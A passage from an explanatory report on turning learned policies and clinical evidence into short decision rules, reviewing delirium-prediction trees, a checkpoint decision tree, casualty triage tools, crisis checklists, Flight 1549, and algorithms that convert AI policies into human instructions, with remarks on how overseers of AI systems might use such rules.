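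These figures come from the same patients the researchers used to build the trees. When they built similar trees on half the patients and tested them on the other half, balanced accuracy after surgery was 70%, compared with 76% for the published tree. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and guessing gives 50%.

In *Translating predictive models into clinical practice*, Wegwarth, Balzer and colleagues (2026) then applied the two trees to routine records of 61,150 patients from the same hospital group. Balanced accuracy fell to 49% for the first tree and 53% for the second, which now caught only 10% of delirium cases. Adjusting the cut-offs raised balanced accuracy to 54% and 59%.

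The new data differed from the original data in several ways. The new patients were adults of all ages, and 9% had delirium, compared with 25% in the original group. The routine records lacked two of the original measures, a score for other illnesses and the site of surgery, so the researchers reconstructed them from diagnosis and surgery codes. The definition of delirium also differed, because a trained team in the original study checked patients twice a day for up to a week, while the routine records contained nurses' ratings from the recovery room. The drop therefore shows that the original trees were unreliable with these records, not that they were wrong about the original patients.

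Wegwarth and colleagues also built two new trees from the routine data. The first, for use before surgery, is based on age, the anesthetist's rating of general health, and whether the operation is on the bones, joints or muscles. The second is based on age, length of anesthesia and existing illnesses, and can be used when surgery ends.

They report that this kind of tree outperformed four standard machine-learning methods, with a balanced accuracy of about 60% compared with 50% to 52%. But those methods caught only 0% to 4% of delirium cases, probably because they flagged a patient only when the predicted probability of delirium was above 50%. A model with that threshold flags almost nobody when 9% of patients have delirium, so the comparison mostly reflects the choice of threshold.

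Giesa, Haufe and colleagues (2024) provide a fairer comparison in *Predicting postoperative delirium assessed by the Nursing Screening Delirium Scale*. They trained models on almost the same group of patients, using up to 375 variables, and set each model's threshold to balance false positives and false negatives.

| When the prediction is available | Short tree: sensitivity / specificity | Fuller model: sensitivity / specificity |
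|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 32% / 85% | 62% / 69% |
| At the end of surgery | 55% / 66% | 76% / 65% |
| With recovery-room data | No tree | 79% / 77% |

The middle row shows most clearly how much sensitivity the simpler tree loses, because the two models have almost the same specificity there. In a group of 1,000 patients, 90 of them with delirium, the tree finds about 50 of the 90 cases and the fuller model about 68, with a similar number of false alarms. The true gap may be slightly different, because the researchers tested the tree on the same patients they used to build it and the fuller model on separate ones.

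False alarms limit the fuller models too. Giesa and colleagues calculate that if ten of 100 patients develop delirium, a model set to catch eight of them would also flag 32 others, too many for a specialized ward.

A hospital with good electronic records may not need a short tree to predict delirium. In *Machine learning-based delirium prediction in surgical in-patients*, a computer model calculated the risk for 738 patients as they were admitted, without extra work for staff, and had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 72.9%. In such a hospital, the tree would be useful mainly as a fallback or to help staff explain a patient's risk. Wegwarth and colleagues did not test whether using the tree changes care.

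The ankle rules kept their accuracy in new hospitals much better than the delirium trees did. One likely reason is that the doctor answers their questions about the injury by examining the patient, so the rules do not depend on how a hospital keeps its records.

### Are rules better than doctors' judgment?

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found that rules were rarely better than doctors' unaided judgment. No rule in any comparison both missed a smaller share of cases and cleared more patients than doctors did. Usually one method missed fewer cases and the other cleared more patients.

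Sanders and colleagues think these differences mostly reflect how cautious each method is. Suppose a doctor misses one case in 100 and sends 60% of patients for tests, while a rule misses three and sends 40%. The better choice depends on how much harm a missed case does and how much an unnecessary test does. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem in their bail study by comparing each judge with the score at the same release rate, which may be one reason their result was clearer. The Michigan tree, which reportedly beat doctors on both kinds of error, seems unusual, and the doctors there were exceptionally easy to beat.

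The review compared doctors against rules applied on their own, so it does not show how well doctors decide when they can consult a rule. Few medical studies have tested this, though it is more relevant to an overseer. Results from general practice are mixed. For instance, two of five studies of rules for respiratory infections found that doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics for sore throats.

### Why doctors leave accurate rules unused

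The reasons doctors give for ignoring a rule often have little to do with its accuracy. In a survey of pediatric emergency doctors in the United States and Canada, 81% said that families would be less satisfied without an X-ray, 53% worried about missing a significant fracture, and about half preferred their own judgment. The concern about satisfaction may be exaggerated, at least for adults. In the trial by Stiell and colleagues, patients who had no X-ray were satisfied with their care, and doctors ordered an X-ray because the patient insisted in only 0.5% of cases.

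In the same survey, 61% of doctors said that nurses ordered X-rays under protocols that did not use the ankle rules. A doctor who applies the rules after a nurse has ordered the X-ray can no longer prevent it. Similarly, someone overseeing an AI system needs time to apply a rule before the system acts, or a way to reverse the action afterwards.

Bachmann and colleagues suggest designing rules around the mistakes that doctors are willing to risk. They imagine an ankle rule with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85%. If 15% of patients have fractures, this rule would spare about 735 of every 1,000 patients an X-ray, compared with 309 for the cautious rule in the earlier table. It would also miss 12 fractures instead of three. If only 30% of doctors were willing to use it, it would spare about 220 patients, fewer than the roughly 278 spared by the cautious rule if 90% of doctors used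 that one. Similarly, a distilled rule's fidelity is a poor guide to its value if overseers won't act on its answers.

Doctors can also misuse a rule that identifies patients who can safely go without a test by assuming that everyone else needs one. The PERC rule, for example, helps doctors rule out a blood clot in the lungs. Everyone aged 50 or over fails it, but not every 50-year-old with chest pain needs tests for a clot. An overseer who uses a rule to cross-check a model could make the same mistake by treating every disagreement as proof that the model is wrong, when it may only be a reason to look more closely.

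The delirium trees are a warning for anyone who keeps using a distilled rule after the model or its cases have changed. Checking whether the rule still matches the model is easier than validating a medical rule, because researchers don't have to wait for patient outcomes. They can run both on recent cases and count how often the two agree. A random sample of 200 cases would be enough to reveal a fall in agreement from 95% to 80%.

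## Rules applied against the clock: checkpoints, casualty triage and operating rooms

A doctor applying the Ottawa Ankle Rules can press the bone again if the answer is unclear, but a soldier watching a car approach a checkpoint has only seconds to decide whether the driver is a civilian or a suicide bomber. In an experiment published in September 2026, Keller and colleagues gave people with almost no military experience a short rule for this decision and counted their execution errors. They tested three layouts of the same rule, so the results also show how much the layout matters.

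### Three questions at a checkpoint

The shortest layout was a fast-and-frugal tree:

1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? If so, let it pass.
2. Is the vehicle failing to slow down or stop? If so, treat it as hostile.
3. Is there any other sign of a threat, such as an intelligence warning? If so, treat it as hostile. If not, let it pass.

A lone driver who slows down but whose car matches an intelligence warning counts as hostile after three questions. The same car would pass after one question if it also carried a passenger.

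The complete tree asks all three questions about every vehicle and has eight endings, one for each combination of answers. The risk table gives a percentage risk for each of the same eight combinations, and the soldier shoots if the risk is above 50%. All three layouts give the same answer for every vehicle, so the rule's accuracy can't explain differences in performance. If the eight combinations are equally common, the fast-and-frugal tree needs an average of 1.75 questions per vehicle instead of three.

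Of the 186 participants, 178 had never served in the military. Each studied one layout for three minutes and then watched simulated vehicles drive up. Vehicles took about 27.5 seconds to arrive if they slowed down and about 16.7 seconds if they didn't. After each decision, the program showed the outcome and whether the participant had applied the rule correctly. Practice continued until the participant had classified each of the eight combinations correctly five times in a row, which takes at least 40 vehicles. About 12 to 15 minutes later, the researchers asked everyone, without warning, to reproduce the rule from memory.

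| | Fast-and-frugal tree | Complete tree | Risk table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles needed to reach the target (median) | 47 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Total time spent reading feedback (median) | 136 s | 198 s | 227 s |
| Execution errors (mean) | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Participants with perfect recall | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

Everyone eventually reached the target, so beginners could learn any of the layouts with three minutes of study and, typically, about 50 practice vehicles. The error rates include mistakes people made while learning, and a trained soldier might make fewer. But the researchers left out 12 participants with unusual error rates, so performance may vary more than the averages suggest.

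Keller and colleagues describe all the effects as large in their abstract, but most of the effect sizes in their tables are smaller. They report r, for which 0.1 is conventionally small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. The fast-and-frugal tree prevented about three errors per 100 vehicles, with an r of 0.20 compared with the complete tree and 0.26 compared with the risk table. Its advantage in recall over the risk table was larger, with an r of 0.48. People with weaker numerical skills remembered the fast-and-frugal tree as well as others did, but not the other two layouts.

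Some participants shortened the longer layouts themselves. Eight users of the complete tree and nine users of the risk table reported that they shot if the driver was alone and there was at least one other sign of danger. That rule gives the same answers as all three layouts. Only one user of the fast-and-frugal tree reported doing this. The longer layouts might have produced more errors if nobody had found the shortcut.

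Early exits saved participants some thinking but may not have let them decide any sooner, because the tree's first question is how many occupants the vehicle has, and they could usually count them only when it was already close. Asking about speed first would not help, because a vehicle that fails to stop is hostile only if the driver is alone, and one that stops may still be hostile. Other trees distilled from policies could have the same problem, since tree-building algorithms usually do not account for how early a person can answer each question.

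The experiment used only three yes-or-no clues, so it can't show how quickly errors increase when a rule has more questions or the clues are ambiguous. It also had no group that worked without a rule. Participants saw all eight combinations repeatedly, whereas a soldier might wave through thousands of harmless cars before meeting an attacker.

### Where the 60% estimate comes from

In *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, Keller and Katsikopoulos built the tree from interviews with soldiers. They examined more than 1,000 reports from checkpoints in Afghanistan, in which 204 civilians had been hurt or killed and soldiers had not averted a single suicide attack by vehicle. They compared the tree's answers with unaided soldiers' decisions and estimated that the tree would have reduced false alarms by 60%. Keller also worked on the later experiment.

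This estimate comes from applying the tree to past incidents, not from measuring soldiers' use of it, so execution errors like those in the experiment could make the real reduction smaller. A low false-alarm rate is also easy to achieve if missed attacks don't count, since a rule that let every vehicle pass would have no false alarms. The reports include no averted attacks, so there is little evidence on how many attackers the tree would have caught. An attacker who knew the rule could also get past it by bringing a passenger. Armed forces have nevertheless used the tree in training before deployment.

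### Sorting casualties

After a bombing or a train crash, the first responders usually have more casualties than they can treat at once. Triage means sorting them by urgency. One widely used rule, START ("simple triage and rapid treatment"), dates from the 1980s, and the New York City Fire Department used it on the morning of September 11, 2001. It works as follows:

1. If the person can walk, the case is minor.
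2. If the person isn't breathing, open the airway. If breathing starts, the case is immediate, and if it doesn't, the person counts as dead.
3. If the person takes more than 30 breaths a minute, the case is immediate.
4. If the person has no pulse at the wrist, the case is immediate.
5. If the person can't follow simple commands, the case is immediate. Otherwise, it is delayed.

START is a fast-and-frugal tree with more than two possible answers. Counting breaths and finding a pulse take time, especially in noise and darkness, and someone with a severed artery may die in the meantime.

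In *The Ten Second Triage Tool*, Park, Vassallo and colleagues (2026) tested a newer British rule that avoids those measurements. The rule has responders check whether the person is walking, bleeding severely, talking and breathing, and whether anything has pierced the torso. It also has them stop severe bleeding and open the airway as they go. The torso check addresses a known weakness of older rules. An analysis after the Paris attacks found that responders had typically given too low a priority to people with piercing wounds to the torso.

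NHS England commissioned the rule for police officers and firefighters as well as ambulance crews, because police may reach an attack first. In the test, 55 volunteers from the three services sorted 37 simulated casualties, most of them actors. Teams of ten responders and a leader took turns, and two later runs used mixed teams of 20. Everyone had 30 minutes of training in the new rule. For comparison, ambulance crews also used the NHS Major Incident Triage Tool, an existing method based on measurements such as breathing rate.

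| Responders and rule | Casualties sorted | Correct | Priority too high | Priority too low | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, Ten Second Triage | 74 | 87.8% | 12.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Police, Ten Second Triage | 74 | 75.7% | 13.5% | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| Fire, Ten Second Triage | 37 | 70.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Mixed teams, Ten Second Triage | 74 | 82.4% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Ambulance, existing tool | 111 | 79.3% | 12.6% | 5.4% | 2.7% |

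Healthcare workers and others applied the new rule at about the same speed, but healthcare workers were considerably more accurate. Park and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it worked about equally well for both groups. When the services worked separately, police and firefighters gave 11 of 111 casualties too low a priority, while ambulance crews made no such mistakes. Speed alone does not explain the gap, since one ambulance team and the fire team both finished in 360 seconds, with 89.2% and 70.3% correct, respectively.

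The tool's name can also be misleading, because the average of ten seconds per casualty is the time for the whole scene divided by the number of casualties, with ten or more people working at once. In the runs with ten responders, each person sorted about four casualties in just over six minutes, or roughly one every 100 seconds. This includes finding the casualties, treating them and attaching wristbands. By the same measure, the existing tool took nearly seven minutes per casualty.

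Eleven of the casualties needed urgent treatment, such as a tourniquet. With the existing tool, the last of them received it after 23 minutes. In seven runs with Ten Second Triage, the last received it after about two and a half to seven minutes. Park and colleagues report an average of 491 seconds for these runs, but this must be a mistake because the longest took 416 seconds.

The speed advantage is probably real but may be smaller than it appears. Responders used the existing tool alone in only one run, the first of the exercise, when nobody had seen the casualties. One of the ambulance teams later sorted the same casualties with the new rule, after more training, although the organizers had moved the casualties around. Responders who used the existing tool after Ten Second Triage also worked faster, taking 900 and 1,020 seconds instead of 1,500.

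Other exercises have produced similar accuracy. In *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*, first responders assigned the correct priority 83.6% of the time, with 12.6% of priorities too high and 3.7% too low. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* reported 75.4% accuracy in a hospital exercise. Real incidents provide much less evidence about execution errors, partly because nobody has set the correct priorities in advance. The hospital study cites an average triage time of 147 seconds per patient, with wide variation, from the response to the 2016 attack in Nice.

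### How often the triage rule itself is wrong

The exercises compare responders' answers with categories that the organizers set in advance, so they mainly measure how well responders apply the rules. *Triage in major incidents* (Xu, Malik and colleagues, 2023) tested the rules themselves on the records of 57,979 injured adults in England and Wales. It checked whether each rule identified the patients who turned out to need urgent, life-saving or limb-saving treatment.

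A modified version of START identified only 54.9% of these patients. The best existing rule, the British military's Battlefield Casualty Drills Triage Sieve, identified 68.2% but raised far more false alarms. Most patients were injured in falls from less than two meters, and half were over 70, so the rules might perform differently after a bombing. Still, the figures suggest that responders could miss many urgent cases even if they applied the rules perfectly.

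These results also show why over-triage, giving someone too high a priority, needs a careful definition. Xu and colleagues report a rate of 66.5% for modified START, five times the rate in most of the exercises. They divide the false alarms by the number of patients the rule flagged, whereas the exercises divide them by all casualties. Of 1,000 patients like those in the records, about 96 would need urgent treatment. Modified START would flag 53 of them and about 105 others. The false alarms are therefore 66.5% of the patients flagged but 10.5% of all patients.

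*Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* cites 50% over-triage and 5% under-triage as acceptable limits. Modified START exceeds the over-triage limit under one definition of over-triage and falls well below it under the other. Meeting the under-triage limit also depends on the definition, since 43 missed urgent cases are 45% of the patients who need urgent treatment but 4.3% of all patients.

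### A triage tree from machine learning

Xu and colleagues also used machine learning to look for a better rule. They trained four kinds of model on the records of 135,282 other patients, trying every combination of three to seven inputs from a list of 13. They chose inputs that a responder could assess quickly and left out abdominal and spinal injuries, which are hard to recognize at the scene. For use on paper, they selected a decision tree that needs three facts: whether the patient can breathe unaided, whether the chest is injured, and the patient's mental state. They fitted the tree directly to patient outcomes, so it is data-derived rather than distilled.

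The tree identified 73.0% of urgent cases, about five percentage points more than the best existing rule, and its AUC was 0.78 compared with 0.69. But the records do not show whether a patient was breathing unaided at the scene, so the researchers assumed that anyone who received an advanced airway procedure there was not. They also counted anyone who had such a procedure before reaching hospital as an urgent case, so the tree's input partly contains the answer it is supposed to predict.

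The information about chest injuries came from hospital assessments, which can reveal damage that a responder at the scene would not see. A fair test would use only what responders observed. Xu and colleagues could not check the tree on a second set of patients because the military records they had lacked the necessary details about mental state. They advise against using the tree until someone has done that check.

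They were able to check a second tool, which runs on a portable device and also considers whether the injury was blunt or penetrating. It identified 97.6% of urgent cases among 5,956 military patients, up from 77.9% among the civilians. But its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.78, so it probably also flagged many more patients who didn't need urgent treatment.

### Checklists for a team in a crisis

The checkpoint and triage rules help people choose between categories. In an operating room, the team may know what is wrong but forget part of a long treatment. *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga and colleagues, 2013) tested whether written lists prevent this. Seventeen teams from three hospitals managed 106 simulated crises in a mock operating room. Each team used a set of checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory for the other half. According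 to NEJM Clinician, the crises included severe allergic reactions, heavy bleeding and air bubbles in the bloodstream.

Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps when they had checklists and 23% when they did not. Each team worked under both conditions and did better with the checklists, so the improvement can't simply reflect better teams having received them. Adjusting for the hospital, the type of crisis, learning and fatigue made little difference. Ninety-seven percent of participants would want the checklist used if they were the patient.

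In *Medical crisis checklists in the emergency department*, Dryver and colleagues (2021) found an even larger effect in four Swedish emergency departments. They tested staff during normal shifts, in the rooms where they treat patients, and gave them 15 minutes for each of 76 simulations. The teams had not seen the checklists before. The median team completed 85.7% of the necessary treatments with a checklist and 38.8% without one, even though staff could consult pocketbooks and the internet. The benefit was similar regardless of how experienced the senior doctor or nurse was.

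Almost every team ordered the standard first treatment for the condition, so the checklists mainly helped when that treatment failed. The lists appeared on a screen everyone could see. Selecting a treatment opened a window with details such as the dose, the reasons not to give the drug, and where that department kept it. With a paper list that only named the drug, staff would have had to find this information while the patient deteriorated.

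The trial did not test whether staff could choose the right checklist, because the diagnosis was obvious and the researcher running the simulation opened the matching list. Someone overseeing an AI system may have to choose between several rules, each for a different kind of failure, before knowing what has gone wrong.

### A checklist that was longer than the emergency

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of geese shortly after taking off from New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. It landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries.

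The NTSB's official investigation report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), found that the crew had used the best checklist available but had completed only about a third of it. The plane never rose much above 3,000 feet, and Airbus had designed the three-page checklist for engine failures above 20,000 feet, where most such failures were likely to occur and a crew has more time.

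The first part of the list covered restarting the engines and included three 30-second waits, which alone would have taken 90 of the roughly 210 seconds between the bird strike and the landing. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too damaged to recover, because nothing in the cockpit showed how bad the damage was. The crew never reached the third part, which covered landing on water.

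The captain took one of the most important steps out of order when he immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity. The list placed this step after the first restart attempts, and the plane would have landed before he reached it had he followed the list in order. Starting the unit early kept the plane's stall protection working. However, he flew more slowly than the gliding speed the list would have advised, which contributed to a hard landing and damage to the fuselage. The investigators attribute his low speed partly to stress and workload.

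The list was so long partly because Airbus had tried to make it easier to use. Crews in earlier accidents had found it difficult to jump between procedures, so in 2005 the company moved the instructions for landing on water into the engine-failure checklist. A combined list saves people from having to search for the next procedure, but it can leave an urgent step on the third page.

A "gate" avoids some of this difficulty. It is an instruction to skip ahead under a certain condition, such as when the plane is below 3,000 feet. On Flight 1549, a gate at that height would have sent the first officer within seconds to the instructions for landing on water. A gate works like an early exit in a fast-and-frugal tree, except that it leads to another part of the procedure instead of a final answer. It is useful only if the crew can see immediately whether the condition holds, as they could for altitude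 on Flight 1549 but not for the state of the engines' internal parts.

The NTSB recommended a separate checklist for engine failures at low altitude. It also recommended guidelines that account for the order of critical steps, the time a list takes and the crew's mental workload. Checklist length had also mattered in 1998, when the crew of Swissair Flight 111 tried to use a list that would have taken about 20 to 30 minutes. The plane crashed 20 minutes after they detected a fire.

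The time available for applying a rule also has to cover recognizing the problem and finding the right page. In simulations of Flight 1549, pilots who turned back immediately reached a runway in eight of 15 attempts, but the pilot failed to reach one in the only attempt with a realistic 35-second delay.

### Practice and a second pair of hands

The crew of Flight 1549 saved some of that time by dividing the work. The captain flew and chose where to land while the first officer worked through the checklist. The first officer had just finished training, so he recognized at once which procedure applied and had the checklist out before the captain asked. The Swedish hospital teams also had a nurse or medical secretary manage the checklist on the screen, which left the person treating the patient free to keep watching them. No group in the trial used the same list without someone assigned to manage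 it, so it is unknown how much of the benefit came from that role. An overseer working alone would have to watch the system and keep track of the rule at the same time.

Practice seems to make triage faster. In *A concept for major incident triage*, emergency workers averaged 22 minutes to sort all the casualties in a simulation before a course and 10 minutes afterwards. Some of that improvement may come from having already done the exercise once. Evidence that training improves accuracy is weaker. In *Evaluation of a novel algorithm for primary mass casualty triage by paramedics*, a trial with dummies, people who had trained in a related method were right 88.6% of the time, compared with 83.8% for those who had not, but the difference could be due to chance.

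People also need to practice situations where their usual rule will not work. US Airways pilots had practiced losing both engines, but the simulation began at 25,000 feet and always ended with an engine restarting, so they never had to give up on the engines and prepare to land without power. FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025) lists the investigators' finding that practicing the same failure at low altitude would teach pilots to decide which tasks to drop.

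## Instructions and tips taken from learned policies

Experts wrote the checkpoint tree and the crisis checklists, so those experiments show that people can follow a short rule, but not that one can be derived from a computed policy. In two other research programs, researchers computed a good policy for a task, put part of it into words, and measured whether people who read those words made better decisions. Falk Lieder's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems studies how people plan, while Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Wichinpong Park Sinchaisri studied people running a virtual kitchen. Participants did these tasks themselves rather than supervising an AI system, so the results are mainly relevant to fallback use.

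### Planning as paying for information

Lieder's group treats planning as a series of decisions about what to find out next. Someone planning a road trip can look up another hotel price or stop and book. Each lookup costs time or money but may reveal a better route. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, look for the strategy that scores highest on this measure:

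value of a strategy = average value of the final choice − average cost of reaching it

In the laboratory version, a participant sees a map with six paths of three steps each. Every location hides a number of points, and clicking on it reveals the number but deducts one point from the participant's score. The participant then chooses a path and collects the points along it. In one version of the map, the numbers vary little at the first step and much more at the last.

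A smaller, invented example shows why a good planner looks at the last step first. Suppose each path has a near stop worth +2 or −2 and a far stop worth +20 or −20, with each value equally likely, and each lookup deducts one point. If the planner looks at a near stop and finds +2, that path is worth 2 points on average. If it finds −2, it takes another path, worth 0 on average. The lookup therefore adds one point on average, which only offsets the deduction. Looking at a far stop adds 10 points on average for the same deduction. Once the planner finds a +20, no other far stop can be better, so it should stop looking.

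For small maps, a computer can find the best strategy by working backward, a method called dynamic programming. It uses this equation:

V(b) = max( R(b), max over clicks c of { E[V(b′)] − cost(c) } )

- b is what the planner knows so far.
- V(b) is the average result still to come with the best possible planning from b onward.
- R(b) is the average value of the most promising path if the planner stops now.
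- b′ is what the planner will know after click c, and E averages over the numbers that the click might reveal.

The computer starts with the cases where nothing is left to reveal and works back to the case where the planner knows nothing. The number of cases grows very quickly with the size of the map, so for larger problems the researchers approximate the answer with reinforcement learning. Either method produces the teacher, a policy that gives the next click for each state of knowledge.

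### From a computed policy to a flowchart

Skirzyński and colleagues' program, AI-Interpret, turns the teacher's clicks into a logical formula:

1. It runs the teacher many times and records each click, along with what the teacher knew at that moment.
2. It describes every possible click with yes-or-no features that the researchers wrote in advance, such as whether the location is at the last step.
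3. It treats the clicks that the teacher made as positive examples, and the clicks that the teacher could have made instead as negative examples.
4. It fits a decision tree to separate the two, then joins the features along each path to a "yes" with "and".
5. It joins those paths with "or".

The result has the form "(A and B) or (C and D)", which logicians call disjunctive normal form. A click fits the strategy if all the conditions in at least one bracket are true.

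Some of the teacher's behavior may be too idiosyncratic for any short formula. AI-Interpret therefore groups similar demonstrations, looks for the largest set of groups that a simple, high-performing rule can describe accurately, and leaves out the rest. The researchers deliberately give up some fidelity to get a rule that people can use.

The final step is to draw the formula as a flowchart. In three experiments, Skirzyński and colleagues found that flowcharts improved people's planning and decisions on three kinds of problem. In a fourth, the flowcharts helped more than training that gave people feedback on their performance and told them the right decision after each mistake.

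However, the flowcharts were tedious to use. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) explain in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* that a person must first think of a location to click, then answer the flowchart's questions about it. If the result is "don't click it", the person has to think of another. They can stop only when they are sure that the flowchart rules out every remaining location.

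### From a flowchart to ordered instructions

Becker and colleagues therefore wrote a second algorithm, DNF2LTL, which converts a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) into linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL is a formal language for describing the order of events, with operators such as "next" and "until". The algorithm works as follows:

1. It splits the formula at each "or", so that every part becomes a possible step.
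2. It goes through the recorded clicks and notes which part was true at each moment, which gives the order of the steps.
3. For each pair of consecutive steps, it looks for a condition that is false during the first step and true when the second begins. This becomes the "until" condition. If several conditions fit, it keeps the one that makes the recorded clicks most probable.
4. It connects the steps, adding "unless" where some runs ended early and "go to step 2", for example, where the sequence repeats.
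5. It deletes any feature whose removal makes the recorded clicks more probable.

A dictionary then translates the result into English. Much of the work is still manual, because the researchers supply the features, the possible "until" conditions and the dictionary. They also tested several wordings in pilot studies and kept the one people followed most closely.

The algorithm produced a single step with an "until" condition for the map where the last step varies most. The table shows this strategy for the road trip, where the last step is a hotel in an airport city. The left-hand column illustrates it as a flowchart, and the right-hand column paraphrases the instructions participants read.

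| Flowchart, for one hotel at a time | Ordered instructions |
|---|---|
| Have you found the lowest possible price? If so, don't look this hotel up. | Look up one of the most distant hotels that you haven't looked up yet. |
| Have you already looked this hotel up? If so, don't do it again. | Repeat until you have looked up all the most distant hotels or found the lowest possible price. |
| Is it one of the most distant hotels? If so, look it up. If not, don't. | |

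Suppose there are five stopover cities and three airport cities, and the planner considers the nearest cities first. A planner using the flowchart answers 15 questions about stopovers before looking up a price, while one using the instructions goes straight to an airport city.

### How well people followed each format

To measure only how well people could follow a strategy, Becker and colleagues disguised the task in their first experiment. Participants thought they were entering a pass code and did not know that the numbers were rewards. The program color-coded each location's features, so participants only had to match colors. Each person worked through ten maps and lost 20 cents of a $2 bonus for every map on which they made a wrong click or stopped early.

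One group used a flowchart that AI-Interpret had generated. The other read a two-sentence instruction to click locations marked green and orange until they found a +10, then those marked blue and pink. The researchers wrote this instruction by hand, so the experiment did not test DNF2LTL.

| | No aid | Flowchart | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 21 | 21 |
| Agreement with the strategy | 31% | 68.8% | 85.2% |
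| Average time | Not reported | 31.6 s | 21.0 s |
| Average score the clicks would have earned | 4.2 | 5.5 | 6.6 |

Agreement is the share of a person's clicks that fit the strategy, with missed clicks counted as errors. The two aided groups differed significantly in agreement and time, but the difference in their scores could be due to chance. The people without an aid came from an earlier experiment in which they tried to score as many points as possible. They had no strategy to follow, so their 31% agreement measures how much ordinary planning overlaps with the computed strategy, not execution errors.

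People who read the instructions improved by about 1.3 percentage points per map, while those with the flowchart did not improve. About 15% of the clicks in the instructions group were still wrong or missing, although the rule was only two sentences long and the colors removed most of the difficulty. In an ordinary planning task, people would also have to work out for themselves whether each feature was present.

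This result comes from 42 people and one strategy, so it is not conclusive evidence that instructions work better than flowcharts, though Becker and colleagues consider it so. Some of the difference may also come from better writing, because people wrote the instructions while a program produced the flowchart.

The result may not apply to flowcharts in general, either. This one was slow partly because users had to think of an action before they could check it. A soldier at a checkpoint already has a vehicle to classify, and an overseer often has an action the AI system has proposed. A flowchart that checks one action at a time might suit that overseer, but the experiment did not test this.

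### Planning a trip and choosing a mortgage

The second experiment tested instructions generated by DNF2LTL on two more realistic tasks. Becker and colleagues analyzed data from 109 people, of whom 55 saw the instructions on screen and 54 did not. The instructions appeared as advice for earning a high bonus, and participants could ignore them. Everyone did each task eight times.

In the road trip, participants had $500 to spend on hotels along a route to an airport city, and each price lookup cost $10. Hotels in stopover cities cost $30 to $45. One airport hotel cost $20, and the others cost $260 to $380. Both groups knew that the $20 hotel existed but not where it was.

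In the mortgage task, participants chose among three loans. Each had one interest rate for the first year, another for the next five years and a third for the last 25. The rates were hidden, and participants could reveal up to three for free. The advice was to reveal the long-term rates first. The loan whose rates fell over time was always the cheapest.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
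| Road trip: dollars left at the end | 237.4 | 276.3 |
| Road trip: agreement with the strategy | 27.9% | 49.8% |
| Mortgage: chose the cheapest loan | 46.8% | 80.7% |
| Mortgage: agreement with the strategy | 50.4% | 82.9% |

The advice helped in both tasks, but much more in the mortgage task, where guessing would find the cheapest loan a third of the time. In the road trip task, the $20 hotel costs $300 less than the other airport hotels do on average. If lookup fees stayed the same, the $39 improvement would correspond to finding that hotel on about one more trip in eight.

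The benefit was smaller partly because people's lookups matched the road-trip strategy only about half the time. Becker and colleagues found that, averaged over both tasks, people looked first at an immediate outcome, such as a nearby hotel, in 35% of the trials in which they departed from the strategy, and looked at nothing in 21%. In another 31%, they began with a distant outcome but departed from the strategy later, usually on their second click. Some people may therefore have understood where to start but not that they should repeat the step.

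The researchers could not tell whether participants understood why the strategy worked or just followed the advice. The difference matters when circumstances change. For example, a borrower who plans to sell the house after three years should compare the early rates, but someone who had learned only to look at the long-term rates would compare the wrong ones.

The advice also stayed on screen throughout, so the experiment does not show whether people could have used it from memory. Lieder's group has a separate method for that, a computer tutor that praises good clicks and makes people wait after bad ones, longer for worse clicks. According to Becker and colleagues, people who trained with the tutor also planned better in a different version of the task.

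### Choosing the tip that helps people most

Instructions from DNF2LTL cover a whole strategy, including parts that people may already follow. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for one tip that corrects an expensive mistake. A tip has the form "if this condition holds, take this action". Anyone who adopts it follows the tip when the condition holds and otherwise decides as before. If π_H is the person's usual policy and ρ is a tip, π_H ⊕ ρ is the combination, and the goal is:

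best tip = the ρ with the highest J(π_H ⊕ ρ)

As before, J is the average total reward. The difficulty is that the researchers have records of people working without the tip, not with it. They assume that the tip will hardly change which situations people get into. The identity behind VIPER, the tree-building method described earlier, then gives an estimate that uses only the existing records:

J(π_H ⊕ ρ) − J(π_H) ≈ E[ Σₜ ( Q∗(sₜ, action with the tip) − Q∗(sₜ, action without it) ) ]

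Q∗ is defined as before, with the optimal policy as the teacher. A term is zero if the tip does not apply or the person already does what it recommends. A tip therefore scores highly only if it would change what people do in situations where a mistake has serious consequences.

For example, a tip that changes two decisions per game and saves 1.5 steps each time scores 3, while one that changes six decisions but saves only 0.1 steps each time scores 0.6. A tip about something essential that everyone already does scores 0 because it changes no decisions.

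In the kitchen study, the researchers trained a neural network to play the game and used its play to estimate Q∗. They then scored every possible tip on the recorded games of the weakest quarter of players. They discarded tips that applied in fewer than 10% of situations or contradicted the network more than half the time. They also merged rules about individual burgers into general ones, such as "server should cook twice". In pilot studies, players could not apply combinations of tips.

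A tip chosen this way reveals little about the network, because it depends as much on people's mistakes as on the network's policy. An overseer who knew only that the server should cook twice could check that part of the network's plan but not the rest.

### Running a kitchen without its chef

In the game, a player assigns work to a virtual kitchen staff and tries to serve four burgers in as few steps as possible. Someone must chop the meat for each burger, cook it, and then plate it. Some workers need fewer steps than others, and players learn how fast each worker is only by assigning tasks.

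| Worker | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
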